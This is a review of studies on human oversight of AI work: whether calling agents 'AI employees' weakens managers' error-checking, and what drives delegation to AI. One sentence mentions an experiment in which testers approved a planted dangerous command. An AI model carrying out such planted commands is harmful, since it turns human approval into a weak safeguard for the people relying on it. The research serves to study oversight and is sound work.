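A developer who approves Claude Code's commands usually started the session, so they know it is their job to check them. A manager may instead receive work from an agent that someone else in the company set up. Some companies give such agents a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart, and call them AI employees. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this label changes how well managers check the work.

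A survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance found that 31% said their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisation chart or a similar chart of who does which work. The draft gives the example of an imaginary accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which does much the same job as the manufacturer's invoice agent and needs a manager to approve each payment. Such an agent could run on the same software as an ordinary AI tool and differ only in having a formal role in the company.

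### The experiment

About a week after the survey, the managers had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents with planted errors. Those in human resources reviewed job descriptions and those in finance reviewed budgets. The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of where the drafts came from:

- The manager had produced them with an AI tool that they had recently started using.
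- ALEX-3, an AI employee, had written them. It had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the organisation chart.
- Alex, a human employee, had written them. Alex had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart.

Of the 1,261 managers, 857 took part in this second session, 813 of them passed an attention check, and 713 submitted reviews. The study's registry entry, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), dates the experiment to January 2026, so the January 2025 dates in the draft appear to be a mistake. Wiles and colleagues marked the March 2026 draft as preliminary. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that a new version followed in July with the same headline figure of 16%.

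### No detectable effect on average

Across the whole sample, the label made no detectable difference to how many errors managers found. The AI tool group found 41% of the planted errors, and the other two groups were within one percentage point of that. The sample was large enough that an average drop of more than about four percentage points is unlikely. Managers' requests for further review and their confidence in signing off also barely changed.

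Some managers may not have taken in the label. Afterwards, about 24% of the AI tool group and about 11% of the AI employee group could not correctly say who had drafted the documents. This would somewhat weaken any effect of the label, but most managers knew who the drafter was supposed to be.

### Companies that already list agents on their charts

The label did appear to matter to managers whose companies list AI agents on their organisation charts. The table shows the results for these managers as percentage-point changes relative to the AI tool group.

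| Outcome | AI tool group | Change for "AI employee" | Change for "human employee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 37% | −7 | +5 |
| Flagged passages that were planted errors | 70% | −8 | +2 |
| Managers who requested further review when it could cost them | 50% | +22 | −14 |
| Responsibility assigned to the manager | 51% | −9 | +6 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 | Not applicable |
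| Responsibility assigned to the team | 21% | +3 | +7 |

Wiles and colleagues summarise the fall in performance as 7 percentage points, or 16%. Those two numbers imply a baseline of 44%, which is easy to mistake for the share of errors that managers found. It is actually their average F1 score, which combines recall (the share of planted errors found) with precision (the share of flagged passages that were planted errors):

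F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly. Precision is 70%, recall (the share of errors found) is 35% and F1 is 0.47. In the experiment, recall fell from 37% to about 30%, a relative drop of 19%. Three of the four researchers work at the consultancy BCG, whose *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports a similar drop of 18% but presents it as a finding about managers in general.

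### More requests for a second review

When a second review was free, 98% of the managers in the comparison group asked for one. The researchers therefore also offered a version in which managers who asked could gain or lose reward tickets. They gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers who did not ask kept the tickets they had.

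Under these rules, managers should ask for another review whenever they think they probably missed most of the errors. A request may therefore show that a manager recognises their own review was poor, rather than that they want to pass on the work. At companies with agents on their organisation charts, the "AI employee" label increased how often managers' requests matched their actual performance by about 17 percentage points. With the label, these managers checked the work less well and were more likely to ask for help when they needed it.

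Extra reviews could make up for managers' weaker checking of work attributed to an AI employee. If a second reviewer finds 37% of the errors left in the documents they receive, the two reviews together find about 49 of every 100 errors, whether the work is attributed to an AI tool or an AI employee. With an AI tool, the manager finds 37 and passes on half the documents, and the second reviewer finds about 12 more. With an AI employee, the manager finds 30 and passes on 72% of the documents, and the second reviewer finds about 19 more. The company therefore pays for 72 second reviews per 100 documents instead of 50. If the second reviewer is also less careful with an AI employee's work and finds only 30% of the remaining errors, the total drops to 45. The experiment recorded only requests for second reviews, so it does not show what the reviewers would have found.

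### Does unclear responsibility explain the result?

Wiles and colleagues propose that the label changes who seems responsible for an error. Managers who draft a budget with a tool, such as a spreadsheet, see the result as their own work. If an employee drafts it, they see the employee as at least partly responsible. A company can retrain or discipline a human employee, but it cannot hold an AI system accountable in the same way, so managers shift responsibility to something that cannot bear it. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". On this account, managers who feel less responsible check less and leave more to the next reviewer.

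Managers in the human employee group did not miss more of Alex's errors, which suggests that managers do not simply check any subordinate's work less carefully than their own. In The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles suggests that managers feel answerable for the people they supervise but may regard an AI employee's mistakes as the fault of the technology team or of the executives who wanted it. The responsibility ratings support only part of this explanation. Managers at companies with agents on their organisation charts shifted blame to the AI system but not to their organisation's leaders, whose share fell by about 3 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

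Greater trust in the AI employee could also explain why managers checked less. Wiles told HCAMag that managers tend to assume their company would not have assigned them a bad AI employee, but do not necessarily think its work is good. There was no sign in the experiment that the label made managers more confident in signing off, which favours the explanation based on responsibility over the one based on trust.

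Other results in the draft count against the responsibility explanation. At companies with up to 1,000 employees, the AI employee label moved about 6 points of responsibility from the manager to the AI system. Yet compared with the AI tool group, these managers found as many errors and did not ask for more reviews, so a shift of that size was evidently not enough to change how they checked.

Managers also assigned responsibility after they had finished reviewing, so those who suspected they had done badly may have blamed the AI. The researchers randomised the label but not responsibility, so a more direct test would give every manager the same AI employee and tell only half of them that they would personally answer for any errors.

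People may also disagree about who is responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that pairing an employee with AI can make the employee seem mainly responsible, especially in sensitive decisions such as lending and hiring. The two findings are compatible if a manager blames the AI for an error and everyone else blames the manager. The manager would then not feel responsible for the work they review until something went wrong.

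### How far to trust the subgroup result

When an experiment finds no average effect, researchers can often find one in some subgroup by chance, so it matters whether they chose the subgroup before they saw the data. The public part of Bedard's registry entry lists the outcomes and the characteristics used to balance the groups (profession, frequency of reviewing and daily use of AI), but it does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included the split by organisation chart. The researchers did at least ask about the charts before the experiment, so the labels cannot have influenced those answers.

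The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the final sample worked at companies with agents on their charts, each of the three groups had only about 60 such managers. Wiles and colleagues estimate that the label's effect on the share of errors found was 8.6 percentage points worse at these companies than elsewhere, but the true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 16 points.

A difference in F1 as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The draft also splits the managers by daily AI use, by whether they work in technology and by company size. If the four splits were independent, the probability of at least one producing such a difference by chance would be about 12%. The increase in requests for review is more convincing, since the same calculation gives less than 2%. The shift in responsibility is the least certain of the three, because it misses the usual 5%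 threshold for statistical significance even without this correction.

Companies with agents on their charts differ from the others in several ways:

| Characteristic reported by managers | Agents on chart | No agents on chart |
|---|---|---|
| Company has more than 10,000 employees | 31% | 17% |
| Respondent is a manager, not a director or executive | 43% | 30% |
| Respondent's own manager encourages AI use | 71% | 53% |
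| Respondent uses generative AI at least weekly | 85% | 77% |
| Respondent says they review AI content more thoroughly | 66% | 59% |

None of the draft's other splits shows the full pattern of fewer errors found, more requests for review and less responsibility taken. This makes AI use, industry and company size less likely explanations. But the draft doesn't report a split by seniority, and less senior managers may be more willing to ask for a second opinion. The researchers also didn't randomly assign which companies put agents on their charts. The results therefore show only that the label may matter more at companies that already have agents on their charts, not that adding an agent would weaken a company's checking.

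The AI tool was also new to the manager, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and a manager might reasonably check a new tool more carefully. Comparing ALEX-3 with Alex, the human employee, avoids this problem because both had been there equally long. At companies with agents on their organisation charts, managers found about 42% of the errors in Alex's work and 30% in ALEX-3's, but both figures are rough because there were so few managers. Wiles and colleagues also report a formal comparison with the human employee group, but it is the same regression with a different baseline, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

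### What managers miss when they review by hand

Experienced managers reviewing familiar kinds of document missed about 59% of the planted errors in the AI tool's work. The "AI employee" label lowered detection by a further 7 percentage points at some companies. The low detection rate is better established than the label's effect because it appears across the whole sample. Approval fatigue is unlikely to explain the missed errors, since managers reviewed only five documents and all of them contained errors.

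The true detection rate in this experiment may have been even lower. The draft leaves the F1 score blank for any manager who flagged nothing, which excludes them from the average instead of counting them as zero. If all 100 managers without a submitted review had found no errors, the AI tool group's average would fall from 41% to about 36%. The 36% figure is a lower limit because some of them may have run out of time or given up.

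Managers also raised false alarms; about 30% of the passages they flagged were not planted errors. Huang and colleagues' model of delegation leaves out false alarms.

A company's own managers might find more or less than 41% of errors. Managers in the study had only four minutes per document if they reviewed all five, and a mistake didn't affect their real budget or staff. Managers with more time and more at stake might do better. Researchers also planted the errors, and an agent's own errors could be easier or harder to spot. If the manufacturer's controller did find 41% of errors, manual approval would stop about one of the three faulty invoices that arrive each day. But an invoice with its order and delivery note beside it is probably easier to check than a budget.

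The experiment nevertheless shows that a manager's signature is weak evidence that a document is correct. A company can test how many errors its own managers miss by planting some in the documents they review. Asking managers how carefully they review is less informative. Managers at companies that list agents on their organisation charts were more likely to say that they review AI content thoroughly, but in the AI tool group they found slightly fewer errors than managers at other companies (37% compared with 42%). Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person responsible for each agent's work, but they did not test whether that improves checking.

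### Intent to adopt

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, said managers hoped to make employees more accepting of AI by giving agents human traits or a place on the organisation chart (Fortune, 2026). In the experiment, attributing work to an "AI employee" had no detectable effect on whether managers wanted to adopt AI tools for their own work. About 89% of the AI tool group already wanted to, so there was little room for an increase. Given a choice between hiring more staff and spending the same amount on the AI system, 88% of that group chose the AI system. Managers who were more sceptical of AI might respond differently.

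The AI employee label raised the share of managers who were comfortable with the idea of managing such an agent from 58% to about 69%. It did not clearly change how much freedom managers would give the agent. In the AI tool group, 43% recommended letting an assistant like theirs make at least some decisions without human intervention. The share was about 6 percentage points higher in the AI employee group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

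In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass writes that treating agents as employees also erodes trust and professional identity. The draft bases this claim on correlations in the survey, and the experiment found no effect on managers' worries about their jobs.

All of these answers are stated preferences. The experiment did not measure whether companies use agents, which tasks they assign to them or how much agents may do without approval. The managers could neither refuse to use the AI nor write the documents themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether people who feel less responsible for an agent's work would also give it more work.

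## Whether managers delegate more once they know how well AI performs

A finance director who keeps difficult invoices away from an agent may not know how well it would handle them. If that is the reason, evidence that AI performs well should lead to more delegation. Researchers have tested this by giving managers information about AI and comparing their plans with those of managers given different information or none. Most of these experiments are about AI in general, not agents, and most record what people say they would do.

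### Founders who agree about performance

Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups for *Delegating to AI*, a June 2026 Harvard Business School working paper. According to Antoine Buteau's summary, *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, the startups averaged 16 employees and 66% offered something with a generative AI component. These founders were therefore unusually familiar with the technology.

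The founders estimated how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled human. They also gave the probability that they would delegate this work to a person alone, to a person working with AI, and to AI alone. Colaiacovo and Koning then showed each founder, at random, either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance on this work, and measured how their answers changed.

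The optimistic information raised founders' estimates of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points relative to the pessimistic information, and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points. The effect on willingness was small, but so was the change in founders' beliefs. If the information affected willingness only through those beliefs, each one-point increase in estimated performance raised willingness by about 0.8 points. Founders who became much more confident in AI might then delegate a lot more, but a ratio based on two small changes is too imprecise to extrapolate far. The information may also have affected willingness in other ways, for example by making AI-only service seem normal.

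Beliefs about performance still explained less than half of the differences between founders. Among those who thought AI matched a skilled human on about half of inquiries, some were much more willing than others to let it work alone. Suppose one such founder puts the chance of delegating to AI alone at 20% and another puts it at 70%. If new evidence convinces both that AI matches a human on 60% of inquiries, and each responds at the rate above, their answers rise to 28% and 78%, which are still 50 points apart. A company selling customer-service agents would need something other than a better demonstration to win over the first founder.

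Buteau attributes the remaining differences to founders' willingness to delegate, including their risk tolerance and management style. Some of the differences may instead come from facts the performance question doesn't cover, so two founders with the same attitude to delegation could still answer differently. One startup's customers may ask about forgotten passwords while another's ask about missing wages, so a bad answer would harm the second startup more. One startup may also find it easier to tell which of the AI's replies are good enough to send.

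On average, the founders gave a 74.2% probability of delegating customer service to a person working with AI, 42.2% to a person alone and 39.3% to AI alone. The figures add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of a single choice. They suggest that founders were keen to use AI in customer service but reluctant to let it work alone. The 74.2% is not evidence that founders want a person to approve every reply, because "a person working with AI" could also mean that the AI answers most customers and a person handles complaints.

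### Checking AI that people trust

People may want to check an AI's work even when they think well of it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students, answered questions about the order of events in short videos. After each question, they saw an answer they believed came from an AI, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and then chose what they would do with AI on a similar task: reject its help, use it but check the output independently, or delegate fully. Each participant did this seven times, giving 392 responses.

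| Trust rating | Reject AI | Use it and check | Delegate fully | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 175 |
| 3 | 17% | 71% | 12% | 153 |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | 42% | 64 |

Chiatti and colleagues count ratings of 3 and 4 as high trust. Participants kept control in 79% of these cases, mostly by choosing to check. The share falls to 58% if only the top rating counts as high trust. The same participant was much more likely to choose a stronger form of delegation when they trusted an answer more than usual, but few participants were ready to stop checking until their trust was close to the maximum.

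Checking work can be sensible even when one trusts it. If a clerk is 95% sure that a payment is correct and a wrong payment would cost €1,000, a check that always finds the error is worth €50 on average. At €30 an hour, a two-minute check costs €1, so the clerk should check even if they think highly of the agent and have no particular desire for control.

The participants also had no reason to limit their checking, because they only stated what they would do and did not have to spend time doing it. People may check less in practice than they intend to. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, most of the paid testers approved the dangerous command they were shown.

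Participants became more willing to delegate over the session, even though their trust did not rise. After adjusting for trust, Chiatti and colleagues found that the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation increased by about 22% with each task. Participants may have become comfortable with the system or tired of the task, and the experiment cannot separate the two. If the same thing happens at work, a manager could gradually hand over more without learning anything new about how well the agent performs.

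Half of the participants could also inspect and edit a diagram of the AI's representation of events in the video. They were more willing to delegate than those who saw only text, though the groups were too small and uneven to give a reliable estimate. The diagram did not reliably make their choices match their trust more closely. Giving people something to inspect may therefore encourage them to delegate whether or not it helps them find errors. The experiment did not establish whether the diagram helped with that.

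People preferred to keep a person in charge even before today's models existed. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed people about 100 tasks and found little support for full AI control and strong support for a person leading with AI's help. AI was much weaker then, so its poor performance alone might have explained this preference. Similar answers in 2026 suggest that performance is not the whole explanation, but the two studies asked different people about different tasks.

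### News about productivity and news about jobs

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that compared two kinds of general information about AI. About 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom were surveyed in November 2025, and 1,863 gave enough answers for the main analysis. Each manager watched one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another covered research on how it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

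Managers then said how likely their team was to adopt, expand, reduce or halt its use of AI, and whether they would argue for more or less AI in their organisation. They also answered questions about hiring. The table shows how each video changed the answers compared with the neutral video. The changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary between managers.

| Outcome | Productivity video | Job-displacement video |
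|---|---|---|
| Intent to adopt AI | +0.03 | −0.43 |
| Willingness to argue for AI | +0.11 | −0.46 |
| Planned staffing levels | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| Willingness to argue for hiring | −0.07 | 0.00 |

After the job-displacement video, roughly two in three managers scored below the neutral group's average on intent to adopt AI. The productivity video had no detectable effect on intent to adopt, and the sample was large enough that an average increase of more than about 0.15 standard deviations is unlikely. Managers who watched the productivity video were slightly more willing to argue for AI. This difference is significant at the 5% level, although Merritt and colleagues report no significant average effect in their abstract. It could be due to chance, because it is close to the threshold and several outcomes were tested.

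Many managers already believed what they saw in the productivity video. Beforehand, about 70% had said they expected their team's use of AI to grow, and fewer than 3% expected it to shrink. Their answers had much more room to fall than to rise, which may partly explain why bad news had a much larger effect than good news. The productivity video raised willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams seldom used it, but had no such effect among those whose teams used it often.

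Encouraging information about AI did have an effect in Germany at a time when many companies had less experience with generative AI. For *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (2025), Menkhoff gave randomly chosen firms in a large survey information about AI and followed them for a year. The experiment dates from June 2024, according to its registry entry, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024). Some firms learned that studies had found substantial productivity gains from generative AI, and others learned how many firms in their industry had adopted AI. Both kinds of information made firms more optimistic about AI's potential. If the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, this optimism also made the firm more likely to have adopted AI a year later.

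Menkhoff's result is stronger evidence than a change in stated plans, because it concerns what firms later did. It does not show which tasks they gave to AI or how closely they supervised it. The information led firms to expect more from AI on average, but left them as uncertain as before about its productivity potential.

### Learning what other companies do

Companies may also adopt AI because their competitors have. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) asked 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries to estimate how many similar firms had invested in AI, then gave half of them the true figures. On average, firms underestimated the share in their own country by 14 percentage points. Those shown the true figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33% among the others.

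This increase came mainly from what firms learned about companies in their own country. Firms may have responded because they took similar firms' investment as a sign that AI is worth having, or because they feared falling behind. The response was stronger in less concentrated markets, which points towards fear of falling behind. A firm with that motive might buy agents with little idea of how good their work is.

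However, the evidence on competitors is mixed. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms. Learning the true figures made firms more likely to plan to adopt robots but had no significant effect on their plans for AI, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms may be more cautious about AI because it is newer and many are still experimenting with it.

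A manager could know all of this and still not know what to do with AI. Koning, Hyunjin Kim and Dahyeon Kim tested whether that knowledge is what firms are missing in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), an experiment with 515 startups. All the startups received access to leading models and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

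Antoine Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* describes one of the case studies, which was close to the manufacturer's situation. In it, a company had automated all eight steps of collecting customers' payments. This example suggested to founders that they could hand over the whole process, whereas an ordinary lesson on AI might have shown them how to draft a payment reminder.

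Startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the others. Buteau's figure of 2.7 additional uses implies an increase from about six to about nine. The additional uses were mostly in product development and strategy. The startups also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The largest revenue gains were among the most successful startups, so seeing the case studies would probably not double a typical startup's revenue.

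The groups differed in more than the case studies. The workshops also explicitly encouraged founders to apply AI across their companies, according to the registry entry, Kim, Kim and Koning's *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025). Founders reported their own uses, so some may have listed more because the programme had urged them to find more. That would not explain the higher revenue. But examples of AI working well elsewhere may also have made founders more confident in its performance, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of knowing where to use AI from the effect of believing that it works.

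Kim and colleagues also don't list the quality of the AI's output among their planned outcomes. The number of uses shows that startups gave AI a wider range of tasks, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked the results or how much the AI could do without approval.

### Why managers hold back

Managers are reluctant to delegate to AI partly because they do not know how well it performs. The startup founders were more willing to delegate when they were more optimistic about AI, and greater optimism led some German firms to adopt it. This explains less of the reluctance among managers who already use AI and think it works. Many managers in Merritt and colleagues' experiment already held that view, and another summary of productivity research did little to change their plans.

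Concern for staff does not easily explain why information about job displacement reduced managers' intent to adopt AI so much. The video did not lead managers to argue harder for hiring or against layoffs, as such concern should have, and they planned lower staffing levels after watching it. They also saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI, and these two changes account statistically for about 70% of the fall in intent to adopt. Merritt and colleagues randomised the videos but not these beliefs, so the result does not establish that the beliefs caused the fall. They suspect that a general sense of uncertainty made managers more cautious about both AI and hiring.

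Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025) registered a more direct test in *Firms' Reactions to Information about Workers' AI Acceptance*. They planned to tell some managers how much workers in their sector accept AI before asking about adoption. If managers hold back because they overestimate their staff's objections, this information should make them more willing to adopt AI. It would have less effect on managers who worry about layoffs regardless of what their staff think.

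People who trust the AI may still want a person involved because they value control for its own sake, or because errors have serious consequences and checking is easy. To show that people value control for its own sake, researchers would need to find people who insist on it even when they have to give something up for it and it does not improve the result. Experiments that vary how much control people have come closer to doing this.

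The startup experiment is the best evidence that companies sometimes do not know where AI would be useful. Both groups had the models and the training, so a lack of access or technical skill cannot explain the difference between them. The founder survey also fits this explanation. According to Buteau, founders who had formally built AI into their companies' workflows estimated they would need 91.4% more employees without it, compared with 24% where staff used AI informally. But these are the founders' own estimates, and companies may have built AI into their workflows because it was already saving them a lot of work.

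This explanation makes withheld tasks harder to identify. The manufacturer's finance director may have decided not to give the agent supplier disputes, or may never have thought of doing so, and usage records look the same in both cases. Better oversight might change the director's mind in the first case, but in the second the director needs an example of an agent handling disputes.

The explanations can all be correct because they apply to different decisions. News about displaced workers affected whether managers wanted more AI, and case studies affected which tasks startups gave it. A desire for control mostly concerns how far AI may act alone. For example, a manager could learn of ten new uses for an agent and still insist on approving every action it takes.

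### Evidence from a company's own work

Managers and founders in these experiments received information about AI's performance in customer service, its effects on productivity or jobs, or its use in other companies. None of them learned how often a particular agent made mistakes on their own company's work. The experiments therefore show how managers respond to general claims about AI, but not how they would respond to a successful trial.

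The manufacturer's finance director has good reason to discount general claims about AI performance, because an agent may process invoices well at the average company and badly at one whose suppliers send handwritten delivery notes. When the firms in Baumann and colleagues' experiment revised their beliefs, they gave new figures about similar companies only about a third of the weight and their own earlier estimates the rest. If the director expects the agent to get 10% of invoices wrong, reads that the average is 2% and applies the same weight, the new estimate is about 7%. Merritt and colleagues likewise suggest that information about productivity may need to be more specific to change managers' decisions, because managers' own experience will probably override general claims.

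A trial on the manufacturer's own invoices would be more relevant and could show which kinds of invoice the agent gets wrong. The director might still be slow to change their mind. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Those who thought the AI more accurate were more likely to delegate to it. In one version of the experiment, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted.

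Even a convincing trial would not make later payments easier to check, and this difficulty can also hold back adoption. Cyvl's hesitant road-inspection customer was persuaded by learning that it could check the tool's results, not by learning that they were more accurate.

Managers may hold back from delegating to an AI agent because they don't know how well it performs or because its work takes too long to check. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by running an agent on past work from many companies. Researchers would show a random half of the managers how the agent had performed on their own company's work, and independently give a random half a quicker way to check its future output. They would then record which tasks each manager handed over and which actions still needed approval. The first explanation would be right if only the performance results increased delegation,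 and the second if only the quicker checks did.

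## Whether user control or outside regulation makes people readier to use AI

Experiments suggest that giving users control over AI makes them readier to use it, while news of outside rules makes them less ready. A manager who doubts an AI system may still agree to use it if they can overrule it. The manufacturer's controller, for example, might accept the invoice agent more readily if they could cancel any payment it proposes and choose when to do so. A law requiring the company to document how it checks each payment also creates oversight, but an outside body imposes it and the company cannot opt out.

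### The right to adjust a forecast

The idea that user control increases use draws heavily on research on statistical forecasting that predates today's AI agents. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) built on their earlier finding that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than a person's.

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. All learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Most then had to commit to either the model's forecasts or their own for all 20 students. The researchers randomly varied how far people who chose the model could change its forecasts. A second experiment,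 with 816 people online, tested smaller adjustments.

| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 points on each | Not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 points on each | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 points on each | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | Not tested |

People were about as likely to choose the model when they could adjust each forecast by two points as when they could adjust it by ten. Yet a two-point adjustment could add almost nothing to their earnings. The bonus in the second experiment fell by 10 cents for every five points of average error. Someone who moved every forecast two points in the right direction would have cut the model's usual error from 17.5 to 15.5 points and still earned the same 20 cents. Participants may not have worked this out,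 but a realistic hope of earning more can hardly explain why the share choosing the model rose from 47% to 68%. They seem to have wanted some say in the result for its own sake.

People's adjustments did little to improve the model's accuracy. In a third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 points were off by 17.9 points on average, and those who chose to use them unchanged were off by 18.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5. Control therefore helped mainly by persuading people to use the model. An oversight mechanism could likewise increase adoption without catching many mistakes.

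Having some control over the model also made people more willing to use it unchanged later. In the first round of the third experiment, some participants could adjust the model and others had to use it unchanged. All of them then chose a method for the second round, and 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of the others. This resembles a company that approves an agent's actions at first and later lets it work alone. However, the participants who could not adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they could not discover how poor their own judgement was.

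Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use forecasts they could adjust, whether the forecasts came from a model or another person. The right to adjust forecasts by up to five points raised the share of people who accepted a model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who accepted an earlier participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

In these experiments, individuals chose whether to use a model's forecast. The model took no actions, and a bad prediction cost the participant a few cents or dollars. A finance director who lets an agent pay suppliers has more to lose, and may want enough control to stop a bad payment.

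### Adviser, coach or delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested people's wish for control with an AI that could act for them. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. Players took turns to propose a trade, and the other two accepted or declined. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help:

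- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

All three used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could always make a move without it. The adviser worked much like per-action approval, since nothing happened until the player submitted the move. The table compares what players said they would choose in future with how often they used each kind of help and how much their group gained from trading.

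| Kind of help | Would choose it again | Offers made with AI | Group's gain compared with groups without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | +1% |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +5% |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +16% |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. More than twice as many players preferred the adviser to the delegate, but they used the adviser only slightly more often than the delegate when each was available. A survey of preferences would therefore have overstated their reluctance to let the AI act alone. One reason may be that players chose each turn whether to use the delegate, so they kept some control even in that game.

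The evidence that the delegate raised gains is weaker than the evidence that people preferred the adviser. Groups with the delegate did better than groups without AI by a margin that would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, although it had the same rules and pay.

Players who preferred the adviser may have been acting in their own interests. In the delegate games, players who never used the AI to make an offer gained slightly more than those who did (21.8% of the maximum possible gain against 20.1%). This may be because better bargainers chose to play by hand, but players would still have had no obvious sign that delegating helped. The instructions also gave no information about how well the AI performed. Some players may therefore have wanted control because they did not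 know whether the AI was good, rather than because they valued control for its own sake.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the adviser helped less than the delegate because people weakened its proposals, but this explains little of the difference. About 29% of players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it before submitting it, and they reduced the size of the trade more often than they increased it. Even so, accepted offers made with the adviser's help created almost as much value as the delegate's (3.20 against 3.29 per trade). The gap was larger for accepted offers that players made entirely by hand, which created 2.68 per trade in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. It is unclear why people's own offers were better when a delegate was available.

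Time pressure may have contributed. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took about 11 of those seconds to respond, which left less time to consider the adviser's recommendation. A company that requires approval but gives reviewers little time could have the same problem.

### What managers do when they read about regulation

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, found that information about outside rules made managers less ready to adopt AI. In August 2019, they surveyed 1,245 managers at American healthcare, transport and retail businesses with at least 50 employees. Each manager read one of five randomly assigned texts. Four described laws or regulators, while the comparison text mentioned bias, safety, privacy and transparency but no regulation. Managers then said in how many business processes,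 from none to ten or more, they would adopt AI in the following year, and the average was 3.4.

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, the working-paper version of the study, give the effect of each text compared with the one that did not mention regulation:

| Subject of the text | Change in number of processes | Change as a share of the average |
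|---|---|---|
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | −0.62 | −18% |
| A proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act | −0.55 | −16% |
| California's data privacy law | −0.44 | −13% |
| The regulator for the manager's own industry | −0.39 | −11% |

The first three effects are statistically significant and the last is not. Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation by industry deters adoption less than general regulation does. That is possible, but the two estimates differ by less than the margin of error on either. *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications* (Larsen and Lee, 2022) repeats the 16% figure for general regulation.

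The industry texts also described different policies. Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration aimed to examine AI products before they went on sale, whereas transport managers read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to innovation. Healthcare managers planned only about 3% fewer processes after reading the text about their regulator. This estimate is rough because each group had only around 100 healthcare managers, but it suggests that strict rules do not always deter managers who are used to the regulator. Retail managers planned 23% to 28% fewer processes after any of the four texts, and transport managers showed no clear response to any of them.

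All four texts made managers attach more importance to safety, by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The effect on transparency was clear only for the text about industry regulators. Managers who read about existing law or data privacy also cared more about privacy and data security.

After reading about the proposed general law, managers said they would use AI in fewer processes, but they did not plan to spend detectably less on it. They put about 3 percentage points more of their hypothetical AI budget into developing a strategy and about 2 points less into training staff. They may have wanted to think before adopting more AI, rather than to reject it.

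Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* stresses that these answers are statements of intent. The answers also predate ChatGPT. By November 2025, about three-quarters of the managers whom Merritt and colleagues surveyed said their teams used AI at least weekly. Managers with that much experience might react less to a paragraph about regulation, or more because they now have more at stake.

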